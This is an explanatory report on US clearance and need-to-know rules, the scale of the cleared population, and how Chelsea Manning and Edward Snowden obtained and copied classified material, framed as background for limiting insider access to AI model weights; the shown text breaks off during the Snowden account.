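# Broad access to classified intelligence, the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaks, and what they suggest for access to AI model weights

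## How people are cleared for secrets, how many are, and why so much came to be shared

Classified information is material that US officials have marked for protection because its release could damage national security. A government worker needs two approvals to read it. The first is a security clearance, which officials grant after investigating the person and deciding to trust him or her with secrets up to a given level. The second is a decision that the person's duties require the particular information, under a rule called need to know.

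Three of the largest known disclosures of US secrets came from people who held clearances. Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of documents about US surveillance in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, posted intelligence to chat groups on Discord in 2022 and 2023.

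Manning, Snowden and Teixeira could each open far more classified material than their work required. Such excess access now also matters to companies that build artificial intelligence. Their most valuable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies keep copies in many data centres, where operations staff look after systems and buildings but don't need the weights to do their work.

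### The clearance

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. To see specific classified material, a cleared person should also have a demonstrated need to know it and have signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

To get a clearance, a person needs a federal agency to sponsor them for a post that requires access to classified information. The agency normally pays for the background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95% of these investigations. The sponsoring agency usually weighs the findings and decides whether to grant the clearance. Other agencies must accept the clearance, with certain exceptions. In urgent cases an agency may grant temporary access before the investigation is complete.

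Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in August 1995, sets out what officials look for when they clear someone. The criteria include loyalty to the United States, honesty, discretion, sound judgment, and freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion. These are all traits of the person and have nothing to do with which documents the person will need.

Clearances come in three levels, which correspond to the harm that officials expect from an unauthorised disclosure:

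- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Some intelligence has extra protection, usually on top of the Top Secret level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to read it. Special access programmes protect highly sensitive projects in a similar way. Officials apply stricter eligibility standards to both.

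Most candidates whose cases reach a decision are cleared. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reported refusal rates of zero to 5.9% of initial cases for ten of those agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. The rates are hard to compare because some agencies drop unsuitable applicants earlier in hiring and never record a refusal. Agencies also have good reason to sponsor candidates who are likely to pass, so a low rate doesn't prove that vetting is lax. Still, low refusal rates leave a very large pool of eligible people in widely varying jobs, and a clearance does not distinguish between those jobs.

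Officials used to reinvestigate cleared people at intervals of several years. Continuous vetting, which relies on automated record checks, has largely replaced those reviews.

### Need to know, on paper and on a network

Executive Order 12968 also defines "need to know" as a determination by an authorised holder of classified information that a prospective recipient requires access to specific information to perform, or assist in, a lawful and authorised government function. The decision is therefore made by whoever holds the information, not by a central office or the person who wants to read it.

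This arrangement works well for paper documents. If an analyst wants a report that another office keeps in a safe, the analyst has to ask for it. The officer in charge of the safe can ask what the report is for, check whether that fits the analyst's job, and hand over all of it, one page or nothing. Collecting ten thousand reports this way would take a great many requests, or one so unusual that somebody would remember it.

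On a searchable network, an agency posts its reports to a database, and the system checks that users have an account and the right level of clearance before they can search it. The holder of the information exercises judgment only once, when posting, without a particular reader or purpose to assess. In effect, the holder approves access for everyone with an account. Need to know still binds readers as a rule of conduct, and a reader who opens files out of curiosity breaks it. But at the moment of access only the reader applies the test, and the executive order did not assign that task to the reader.

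Two such networks come up repeatedly in the history of the leaks. SIPRNet is the Defense Department's worldwide network for information up to the Secret level. JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence and serves users across many agencies. People with JWICS accounts have passed a more demanding investigation than the typical SIPRNet user. But need to know poses the same problem on both networks, because even a Top Secret clearance with SCI approval shows that a person is trusted, not what information their job requires.

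Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, told a Senate hearing in March 2011 that his department automatically sent its diplomatic reporting to more than 65 agencies (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012). He added that "not every person with a security clearance needs every piece of worldwide information". He said the government had asked technical experts after 2001 to remove the barriers to sharing, and now had to decide what to share before working out how.

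Kennedy also explained that agencies usually put captions on documents to show how widely they may be shared, instead of having the holder decide case by case. A caption helps only if the receiving agency understands it and keeps the document from too wide an audience, so the originating agency relies on controls it does not run. Kennedy's point about captions holds even though he had a reason to stress the duties of recipients, because WikiLeaks had just published cables that his department had placed in a database open to SIPRNet users.

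### How many people hold clearances

For decades nobody could say how many people were eligible to use these systems. In December 2010 John Fitzpatrick, an ODNI official, told a House subcommittee that the government could check whether any given person had a clearance, but that counting everyone who did meant manipulating databases that "weren't intended to do that". The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, reported the exchange.

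Before Congress ordered an annual count, its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated how many people held clearances. Its estimate was about 3.2 million in 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009, though the 2009 figure left out some people who worked in intelligence. The first annual count, for October 2010, found 4,266,091. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) pointed out that even with a generous allowance for the missing intelligence staff, the 2009 estimate was more than a million too low.

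The following year, ODNI began counting everyone eligible for access, whether or not they had received it. The Federation of American Scientists noted that this produced higher totals and that the earlier figures were not directly comparable, so the table omits the 2010 count. The later rows distinguish people who are only eligible from those "in access", who have also had a briefing that admits them to classified information. ODNI first published that breakdown in its *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. The estimates for 1993 and 2009 appear in the Federation's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and the last row comes from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

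| Date | Cleared (eligible) | In access | In access at Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | about 3.2 million (estimate) | no figure | no figure | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2009 | about 2.4 million (estimate, far too low) | no figure | no figure | Federation of American Scientists |
| October 2012 | 4,917,751 | 3,119,041 | 1,201,957 | ODNI |
| October 2013 | 5,150,379 | 3,091,977 | 1,275,140 | ODNI |
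| October 2016 | 4,080,728 | 2,840,053 | 1,207,164 | ODNI |
| October 2019 | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 1,251,958 | ODNI |

Between October 2013 and October 2019, the number of people eligible for access to classified information fell by about 906,000. About 764,000 of them, or 84% of the drop, came from the group who were eligible but did not have access. ODNI gives as an example of this group people who support the military and might suddenly need classified information for their jobs. The number of people with Top Secret access fell by less than 2% over the same six years and was higher in 2019 than in 2012.

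Part of the decline was deliberate, and part came from better record-keeping. Agencies reviewed whether employees and contractors still required access, and the total fell from 5.1 million to 4.5 million in a single year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). ODNI attributed the smaller reduction of 2017 both to such reviews and to a Defense Department project to improve its records. Removing an eligible person who has no access still has some value, because an agency could otherwise brief that person into access when a need arose. But it does little to reduce the number of people who regularly use classified information.

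Contractors make up a large share of the people with Top Secret access. In October 2019, ODNI counted 472,576 contractors with access at that level, compared with 605,579 government employees and military personnel. Records for the rest did not state the type of employer. The number of contractors had risen by more than 37,000 in a year, while the government figure had fallen slightly.

Several reviews at the 2013 peak treated the size of the system as a danger in itself. The White House budget office warned that growth in clearances was exposing very sensitive information to more and more people. An independent panel on the September 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard found that the Defense Department's yearly clearance approvals had tripled since the 2001 attacks, and wrote that clearances were "too often granted by default". The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared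 Population Rises to 5.1 Million* reported both findings, along with a third review by the Defense Department's own intelligence office. That office agreed that too many people held clearances, but expected that cutting the number would do little to reduce investigators' workload, because they would still have to vet people for government employment in general.

### The newest figures and their reliability

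The latest of ODNI's annual counts to become public is from October 2019. It became public only after the Federation of American Scientists filed a freedom of information request, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). The law still requires a report to Congress every year, but the Congressional Research Service was still relying on the 2019 figures in October 2023. The 2016 count had already appeared late, after an internal dispute over how much to disclose, and without the usual split between contractors and government employees, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

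More recent numbers measure other things. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a "national security population" of about 5.4 million for October 2022, of whom about 5 million worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. That population includes people eligible to hold a sensitive position as well as those eligible for classified information, so comparing it with the 2019 figure of 4.2 million would exaggerate any growth.

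The latest official data, for April to June 2026, cover only the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. They appear in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. The numbers of cleared people with and without access to classified information had both grown steadily, which the council attributed to a hiring surge in the uniformed military and federal law enforcement. The data exclude four intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but include people who have left and remain eligible.

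Using an earlier edition of the same series, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported roughly 4.6 million eligible people in fiscal year 2021 and 5.5 million in early 2026. Between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access throughout. It presented these as figures for the entire cleared workforce, but they cover only the Defense Department's part. They suggest that the previous decade's pattern has continued, with the total changing mainly because of people who are eligible but have no access.

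Such numbers may be unreliable. GAO examined 305 statistics that ODNI had collected on seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, and judged 63% of them either inaccurate (118) or incomplete (73). Many concerned the speed of the process, where a calculation error had made the government look faster than it was.

The problem extends to headcounts. ODNI asks each agency to enter the number of its cleared people in two places on the same form. The entries should match, but at five of the seven agencies they did not. Of the 28 headcount figures that GAO checked, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete, a worse result than for the sample as a whole. In nine cases the two entries differed by at least half of their average. GAO could not tell which entry was right, or whether either was. GAO's website still lists all four of its recommendations to ODNI as open.

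This finding does not overturn the annual counts in the table. ODNI compiled those from three central databases of clearance records and took steps to remove duplicates, whereas GAO tested the quarterly forms that agencies fill in separately. GAO also chose its seven agencies for variety, so its error rates do not represent the whole government. Still, the seven included the vetting agency of the Defense Department, which accounts for about 93% of the national security population. The seven-digit totals are less exact than they look, but errors in the last few digits would not change the broad pattern of several million people eligible and more than a million with Top Secret access.

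### From need to know to need to share

The government had cleared about this many people long before Manning copied her files. According to the Federation of American Scientists, GAO estimated that there were about 4.2 million clearances in 1983, when the uniformed military was much larger. By 2010, a cleared person could reach more classified information from one desk because of a deliberate policy.

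The policy began with the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. Different agencies had held separate facts about the plot, and nobody had put them together. Senator Susan Collins told the 2011 hearing that the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, had found that agencies' failure to share information crippled efforts to detect the plot and perhaps stop it. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the hearing, said agencies had previously treated information as the property of whichever agency had developed it.

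The diagnosis exposed a real weakness in the need-to-know rule. The rule works when the holder of a document can judge who needs it, but in counterterrorism the holder often cannot. An official with a record of a suspicious traveller has no reason to send it to an investigator whose case the official has never heard of, and the investigator cannot request a record without knowing that it exists. Both may follow the rule and still miss the connection. A shared database that both can search removes this obstacle because the holder no longer decides who sees the record.

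Congress responded with several laws. Collins and Lieberman wrote the most important one for information sharing, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The new office gained a programme manager for the Information Sharing Environment. Specialists from different agencies began working together at the National Counterterrorism Center. Lieberman told the hearing that far more information now reached partners in other agencies who had a legitimate need for it.

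Supporters of the change could point to results. Collins said the case of Najibullah Zazi, whom the authorities stopped from bombing the New York subway, showed the value of sharing. Lieberman added that special forces and intelligence agencies had worked together against al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Taliban. He also described a North Carolina chemical supplier's tip to the FBI about odd orders from a student in Texas, who turned out to be building bombs.

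Two failures in late 2009 strengthened the argument for sharing. In November Major Nidal Hasan, an Army officer, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The committee's inquiry faulted how agencies shared information internally and with each other, and Lieberman said that Hasan had radicalised "right under the noses" of the Defense Department and the FBI. On Christmas Day Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. Collins cited both as cases in which agencies had not pieced together or shared information effectively. She said that some agency cultures still resisted sharing almost ten years after the 2001 attacks.

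The two senators were defending a law they had written, and they did not explain how much sharing had contributed to stopping Zazi or what would have happened without it. In describing the failures, Collins also did not distinguish between information that was not shared and information that nobody pieced together. Wider access helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second, and can make it worse by giving analysts more to sift through. The case for sharing is still serious, because withholding information had led to deaths, on a very large scale in 2001.

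That is why the WikiLeaks disclosures did not persuade the senators to return to the old rule. Critics of sharing argued that Manning was able to take most of the material only because it was on a shared system. Lieberman feared that this would become an excuse for hoarding information again, and insisted that the government could both protect secrets and share them. Collins went further, telling the hearing that "the 'need to share' must replace the 'need to know'" in order to detect and stop terrorists.

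Collins favored narrower sharing than that slogan implies. Taken literally, it would abolish the second decision and leave the clearance as the only check. She wanted the government to explore role-based access, under which people would see information that matched their position and the topics they were responsible for, and would need a supervisor's approval for anything else. She contrasted this with making all the information on a classified system available to anyone who could log in. The successes that she and Lieberman listed would have been possible under her scheme, because they depended on getting information about a suspect or an enemy force to the people working on that suspect or force. None of them required an analyst in one country to have free access to diplomatic cables from all the others.

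## Open search across shared databases: the Manning disclosures

Manning joined the Army in 2007, trained in intelligence, and arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq in October 2009. There she worked in a brigade's intelligence section, where her job included downloading reports of attacks and other incidents and plotting them on maps.

### What Manning copied

*United States v. Manning*, the Army appeals court's 2018 opinion published on FindLaw, describes how Manning took the files. She copied incident reports in bulk from the military's databases on Iraq and Afghanistan, took the copies to her living quarters, and sent them to WikiLeaks in January 2010 while on leave in Maryland. Back in Iraq, she copied a cable about a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, then a video of a helicopter attack, 700 assessments of Guantanamo detainees and an Army report on the threat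 from WikiLeaks. In late March she began copying State Department cables in bulk, using an unauthorised program to automate the downloads.

Manning admitted sending about 470,000 battlefield reports and 250,000 cables, according to CBS News. Other sources give a slightly higher total for the battlefield reports. Two Defense Department officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), gave 400,000 for Iraq in *Joint Statement for the Record*, and Williams gave about 91,000 for Afghanistan in *DoD report*. WikiLeaks counted 251,287 cables, according to PBS's *Digging into Wikileaks' 'CableGate'* (2010). Either set of figures totals more than 700,000 documents.

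O'Brien (2011), who transcribed the trial and compared the charge sheets, reports in *Witness* that Manning had approval to read compartmented intelligence but disclosed nothing marked above Secret. Only about 6% of the cables were Secret, 40% were Confidential, and the rest were unclassified, according to BBC News' *Siprnet*.

By early April 2010 WikiLeaks had published the Icelandic cable, the Army report and the helicopter video, but the court's account records no action against Manning at that point. On 20 May she began writing online to Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her on 25 May, and the Army confined her about five days later. WikiLeaks published most of the material while she was in custody.

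Manning pleaded guilty to ten offences, and in July 2013 a military judge convicted her of others but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. Prosecutors had suggested 60 years in prison. The judge imposed 35 years and a dishonourable discharge, according to DVIDS's *Judge Sentences Manning to 35 Years of Confinement* (2013). In January 2017, President Obama commuted the sentence to time served plus 120 days. The appeals court upheld her conviction in 2018 and found that the First Amendment gave her no right to make the disclosures, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018).

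### The dispute over harm and public value

Manning told the court she had hoped to start a debate about the military and foreign policy. She believed the cables would embarrass the United States without damaging it, according to Mother Jones' *Bradley Manning Sentenced to 35 Years in Prison for Classified Leaks*. The files contained matters of public concern. VICE's *Chelsea Manning Leaks Barely Affected US, Classified Report Says* lists widespread civilian casualties, alleged torture of detainees by Iraqi officers, and the video of an airstrike that killed two journalists.

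Officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. In March 2011, Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the disclosures had endangered people who cooperated with the United States. But shortly after the Afghan reports came out, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had written that a review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised. Obama had said that the reports raised no issues that were not already part of the public debate. O'Brien quotes both statements. Obama's remark weakens the case that the disclosures did harm, but also the case that they had public value, because both depend on how much the documents added to public knowledge.

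A Defense Department task force made a fuller assessment, which BuzzFeed News obtained in 2017 and reported in *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports Made In The Wikileaks*. The task force was highly confident that the Iraq files would have no direct personal impact on US leaders there, and it expected no significant impact on operations in Afghanistan. But it concluded that the leaks had put the lives of cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and others at increased risk, so BuzzFeed News went too far in describing the assessment as showing no real harm to US interests.

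The Joint IED Defeat Organization (2011), a military body that works against roadside bombs, studied 111,000 of the Iraq reports. Its staff read a sample of 1,890 and used software to classify the full set. They judged that about 40% revealed something insurgents could use, and rated 13% as high severity. They also predicted that insurgents would intimidate or assassinate local people named in the reports.

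Those were forecasts, and there is little evidence of actual deaths. A year after the Afghan release, a Defense Department spokesman said that officials knew of no Afghan who had been harmed as a result of being named. This is weak reassurance, since US forces might never learn why someone in a remote village had died. There is better evidence of diplomatic damage. Kennedy told the hearing that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information.

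Copying in bulk added to the danger. Manning assured WikiLeaks that the war reports contained nothing that identified sources, but The New York Times searched a sample and found names or other identifying details of dozens of Afghan informants and others who had helped. She could not have checked all the reports, because reading 470,000 of them at one a minute would take almost eleven months without a break, and she sent them about three months after reaching Iraq.

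### How State Department cables reached her desk

The State Department already sent other agencies cables on the subjects each had requested. In 2005 the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence agreed to pay for a more convenient system, a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. It opened on SIPRNet in 2006, according to *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool* (Warrick, 2010). Kennedy confirmed to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the request and the money had come from outside the State Department.

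A cable went into the database if its sender added the caption SIPDIS, for SIPRNet distribution. Courthouse News reported that a former State Department technology chief explained at Manning's trial that stricter captions existed for more sensitive cables. But a department official told Warrick that embassy staff added SIPDIS by rote, often without fully understanding it. The official cited embarrassing material about the German leader Angela Merkel as an example, and doubted that soldiers needed to see it.

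Once a cable was in the database, SIPRNet's search engines could find it. Takai and Ferguson compared the network to a classified internet. Each organisation chose which of its files to share, and a search returned links from every connected agency, except where the owner had restricted access. The usual restriction was a password. Passwords worked poorly on a network that large, because somebody had to administer thousands of them and decide who should have one. Kennedy told Warrick that the State Department was not equipped to assign passwords to the hundreds of thousands of people the Pentagon had authorised. Without passwords, any SIPRNet user could read the cables.

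Each department's rule left it to someone else to decide who could read the cables. Kennedy told the hearing that it would be a grave mistake for his department to decide which private or lieutenant in 65 agencies should get which cable, so the receiving agency had to control access by its own people. Thomas Ferguson, the Defense Department's second-ranking intelligence official, said that the owner of each SIPRNet site decided who could use it. Kennedy called the cable database the Defense Department's, while Warrick, in the press, called it the State Department's. The State Department inspector general's *AUD-IT-12-44-04* later recommended that a chief information officer in that department improve the database. Either rule could have worked if both departments had followed it, but they did not, and nobody checked whether an analyst in Iraq needed a cable about Iceland.

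Kennedy also told the hearing that his department posted some 250,000 cables to the open database but sent 2.4 million, almost ten times as many, to the 65 agencies through other systems. Large-scale sharing evidently did not depend on an archive that every user could search. This doesn't prove that the other systems were safe, because Kennedy did not say how many people read those cables or how agencies stored them. Delivery by subject also limits readers to what someone thought to request in advance, the weakness that had led to the reforms after 2001.

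*Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011), Kennedy's written testimony, describes a compromise the department was considering. Cleared users would search a database that showed only subject lines and similar details, then request the full text through their own agency. They could still discover cables they hadn't known about, but someone else would again decide whether they could read the full text.

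### How many people could read them

News reports suggested that millions of people had access to the cables. A Guardian story, republished as Common Dreams' *US cables leak sparks global diplomatic crisis* (2010), said that more than 3 million were cleared for potential access. Scientific American's *WikiLeaks Breach Highlights Insider Security Threat* attributed a figure of that size to a 1993 GAO report. GAO was counting clearances, as its *Personnel Security Investigations* (1994) confirms. It could not have been counting SIPRNet users, because the Defense Department created that network in the mid-1990s.

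Other estimates varied widely. BBC News reported 2.5 million users without giving a source. Manning's lawyers said that at least a million government employees could see the cables. The State Department's former technology chief could confirm only that 20,000 of its own staff had access.

Takai and Ferguson give the best estimate of the number of SIPRNet users in the Defense Department, 400,000 to 500,000 at about 2,000 locations. Users in other departments would raise the total, perhaps to the 500,000 to 600,000 that the NZ Herald reported. Security Magazine reported that about 4.7 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2010. The department's SIPRNet users equalled only about a tenth of that number, but each of them could search all the cables.

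### The risk that commanders accepted

Ferguson told the senators that the Defense Department had knowingly taken a risk in the war zone. Speed was the priority in Iraq, and commanders wanted troops to be able to search any SIPRNet database, download what they found and carry it to other networks, including those of allies. Many agencies in the United States, by contrast, had blocked copying to discs and drives for a decade or more.

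Computers in the theatre of war also lacked software that might have detected the copying. In 2008 the department began to install the Host Based Security System, which monitors individual computers and can control whether they write to discs. At the time of Manning's downloads it covered about 40% of systems in the continental United States and none in the theatre of war. Ferguson said the systems there were "cobbled together", so each kind needed its own installation. He added that the department had concentrated on outside intruders and had relied on background investigations for insiders.

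The Guardian (2010) reported unattributed suggestions of a different cause, that the authorities had suspended an alarm system in Iraq after troops complained it was inconvenient. Ferguson's account that software had never arrived is better evidence, though he was defending his own department.

Senator Collins was not satisfied, because a law she and Lieberman had written in 2007 already required agencies to install audit tools on classified systems. She pointed out that her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost at once, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months. Evidence at Manning's trial supported her. A forensic analyst testified that he had found more than 149,000 connections to a military server in one day, and the judge asked whether anyone could make that many without software.

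The security expert Schneier (2010), in *WikiLeaks*, found it unsurprising that so many people could read the cables, because nobody can know beforehand what information people will need for their jobs, but he was surprised that nobody had kept logs of who opened them. Some network records did exist, and investigators used them to reconstruct what Manning had done. But the database itself did not keep adequate records, and nobody noticed the traffic at the time.

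Troops did need information quickly. But Ferguson told Lieberman in his testimony that the department had since moved copying to shared kiosks where two people had to take part, and that information still travelled as fast as before. If so, commanders could have had the same speed with much less risk. The need for speed in Iraq also doesn't explain why troops there had cables about unrelated countries.

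### Rank and mission

Much of the surprise at the hearing was about Manning's rank. Collins asked how a low-level soldier could have taken so much. Senator Scott Brown, a lieutenant colonel in the National Guard, said he could not have done it in his wildest dreams. Ferguson replied that rank was "not really so much the issue", because the department based access on a person's mission, and Manning's was to provide intelligence support for military operations.

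He was right about rank, because barring privates from the databases would have stopped junior analysts from doing their work, and a colonel with the same account could have copied the same files. The mission also explains Manning's access to the Iraq reports, which she handled every day.

The department may have assigned accounts by mission, but each account gave access to far more than the mission required. Ferguson himself told Brown that anything without a password was available to anyone on SIPRNet. A finance clerk with an account could have opened the Icelandic cable as easily as Manning did.

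Lieberman presumed role-based access would have denied Manning that much information, or perhaps any of it. Takai and Ferguson were more cautious. They expected such controls to keep a financial analyst away from large amounts of intelligence, but thought a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". On their view, tighter controls could have protected the cables and the Guantanamo files, but Manning would probably have kept her access to the Iraq reports, which made up more than half of what she took.

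### Warnings about Manning herself

General limits on access would not have dealt with warning signs about a particular person. Citing media reports, Collins said that Manning had shown mental health problems and assaulted colleagues, and that supervisors had recommended against sending her to the front lines. Collins asked why none of this had led to a restriction on Manning's access to classified information.

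Ferguson would not discuss an open investigation, but he conceded that, in general, the department had not trained supervisors well enough to recognise worrying behaviour. He also conceded that some supervisors who suspected a problem were afraid to act, partly because it might make them look like failures. He said the department was changing its training. Training alone, however, does little for supervisors who expect to be blamed for reporting a problem.

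Distress and conflict do not point to leaking in particular, and according to the court opinion on FindLaw, Manning was by all accounts an excellent analyst for her rank and experience. Her supervisors may have had little reason to expect a leak, but they didn't have to predict one to suspend her access while they dealt with the problems they could see.

### The first fixes

Gates ordered two internal studies in August 2010, after the first large release. They found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable storage, and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on classified networks. The quickest remedy was to stop computers from writing to discs and drives, which the department had done on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines by March 2011. The rest, largely in deployed areas, operated under strict controls, such as the two-person kiosks.

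Other measures took longer. The monitoring software covered 60% of SIPRNet by December 2010, according to Scientific American, and Takai and Ferguson expected to finish installing it in June 2011. They also planned to give 500,000 users smart cards by the end of 2012, so that systems could reliably identify each reader. The cards would let officials restrict files by role, but officials would still have to define the roles and decide what people in each role should see.

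The State Department left its cables on SIPRNet for months after Manning's arrest. In August 2010 officials believed WikiLeaks might release cables, and told heads of overseas missions to familiarise themselves with the database's contents. They cut off SIPRNet's access only in late November, as WikiLeaks prepared to publish. The cables remained available on JWICS, which fewer people could use, but a plan to show those readers only subject lines was still only a proposal. Two years after the leak, the department's inspector general found that progress on the database's weaknesses had been "very slow", according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *State Dept. OIG*.

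Amit Yoran, a former head of cyber security at the Department of Homeland Security, told Scientific American that classified networks had strong outer defences, but that anyone who got inside had historically been trusted. He was not convinced that the monitoring software would have solved the problem. The block on writing to discs made it harder to carry files out in bulk, but apart from the cables, SIPRNet users could still search and read whatever other agencies had left without a password.

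## System administrators' privileges: the Snowden disclosures

Manning used an ordinary account to take files that any SIPRNet user could open. Snowden was a system administrator for almost all of his time at the NSA. System administrators keep computers and networks running, and they are privileged users, meaning that they have more power over a system than its ordinary users do.

### How an administrator's access differs

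Analysts usually get access by subject. An analyst had to complete training before searching communications the NSA had intercepted, and two auditors then checked whether each search served the analyst's job. Snowden's last supervisor, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described these rules in The Cipher Brief's *Insider Threat Special Report*.

System administrators get access to whole machines rather than to particular subjects. Someone who repairs a file server, backs it up or moves its contents has to be able to handle every file on it, whatever the subject. Administrators have no need to know what the files contain, but on most systems anyone who can copy a file can also read it. One administrator's account can therefore open files on subjects that officials keep separate for everybody else. Snowden's account had limits. His supervisor wrote that as an administrator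 he could reach some servers, shared drives and the inner workings of some databases, but not the raw intercepts.

Bulk copying is also less suspicious when an administrator does it. Analysts read a few files at a time, so a download of a hundred thousand is a warning sign, but an administrator may move that many whenever an office changes servers.

### From the CIA to Hawaii

The fullest official account of Snowden's career is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which took two years. The committee's staff spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's colleagues, but did not interview Snowden or the colleagues themselves, to avoid interfering with a possible trial.

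In 2005 a University of Maryland language centre sponsored Snowden for a Top Secret clearance, and he worked at its reception desk for four months. The clearance let him move into technical jobs. He spent less than a year as a contractor administering systems for the CIA, then joined its staff in August 2006 and trained to run communications equipment abroad. The CIA posted him overseas in March 2007. His supervisor there recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008.

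By early 2009 Snowden was back in Washington and applying to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell soon bought. On 31 March NSA security officers looked him up in Scattered Castles, the database that intelligence agencies share to verify clearances. They found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. About three weeks after the check, an adverse entry from the CIA appeared in the database, but the system did not alert the NSA. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated him differently had it known. The blogger Marcy Wheeler, in emptywheel's *Working Thread*, her page-by-page reading of the review, thought the entry did not seem very serious.

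The CIA took the entry seriously enough to refuse Snowden access in September 2010, when Dell tried to move him to a job supporting the agency's computer systems. Dell put him on leave for three months and then gave him a post that needed no clearance.

Snowden's periodic reinvestigation was another chance for the NSA to learn of the CIA's concerns. A contractor, U.S. Information Services, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse. Government reviewers later called the work incomplete. The investigators had not verified his CIA employment, spoken to his CIA supervisors, or checked his own report of a past security violation. They found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

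Snowden, still employed by Dell, moved to the NSA's centre in Hawaii in March 2012 as a field system administrator. He had taken two counterintelligence polygraphs for the move. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second. The CIA's entry had been in the shared database for almost three years by then, but the committee's heavily redacted public report does not say whether the NSA checked the database again.

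### Copying that looked like work

Part of Snowden's job in Hawaii was to move large numbers of files between servers for other employees. On 12 July 2012, according to the committee, he began copying files in bulk, without authorisation, from the internal sites of the NSA and other intelligence agencies. He then used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives and copied what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched those for files about the decision.

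The NSA's systems raised no alert about abnormal traffic, because Snowden's legitimate duties involved transferring large amounts of data. A fellow administrator did notice in 2012 that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most, and asked him what he was doing. Snowden described a task that fitted his responsibilities, and the colleague apparently accepted the explanation.

The colleague had followed standard security training. But administrators did make transfers of this kind as part of their job, so asking whether they did would not have revealed a problem. It would have been more useful to check whether anyone had ordered that particular transfer, but a colleague at the next desk had no easy way to find out.

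Two officials had given a similar account in NPR's *Officials* (2013). They said that Snowden's duties included moving especially sensitive documents from a shared site on the NSA's intranet to a more secure place. "He was observed, but it was his job," one said. His supervisors did not realise that he was also making copies.

The same officials said that the documents he leaked had all been on that shared site, where anyone with a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval could open them. If so, an analyst could have read the same files, and Snowden's job mainly gave him cover for copying them. The committee's later account, which draws on the NSA's technical reconstruction, adds that he searched his colleagues' drives, which he could do only because he was an administrator. The two accounts are compatible, since he may have leaked little of what he found on the drives. But they suggest different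 remedies, because restricting the shared site would not have protected the drives from an administrator.

Officials disagreed about how much skill Snowden needed. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2014 that the case was a "perfect storm", because Snowden was an expert who knew how to avoid notice. Clapper also acknowledged that the Hawaii site had weaker security than the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, according to MPR News' *NSA* (2014). The committee found that none of Snowden's methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills, and one of the officials who spoke to NPR said he "wasn't that clever". This second view is more worrying because it implies that many other administrators could have done the same.

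### The last job

In late March 2013 Snowden moved to Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst, studying foreign hackers for the part of the NSA that defends military networks. The job gave him his first access to intercepted communications, and he held it for only about a month and a half.

Snowden still could not see everything. His supervisor wrote that he never had access to data from PRISM, a programme for collecting foreigners' communications under a US surveillance law. He twice asked how to get access, which did not seem strange because his parent team at headquarters had it. The supervisor thought his knowledge of PRISM came from a slide presentation and perhaps from colleagues.

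The committee found that the new job let Snowden open more documents on the NSA's networks, and that he later took many of them. He copied them after hours at his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away, where he no longer had any work to do. His supervisor suspected that the NSA had also left some of his administrator privileges in place, because he finished one job on a Friday and started the next on the Monday. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. Even if the NSA had removed those privileges, he would still have had both an analyst's access and the use of an administrator's workstation.

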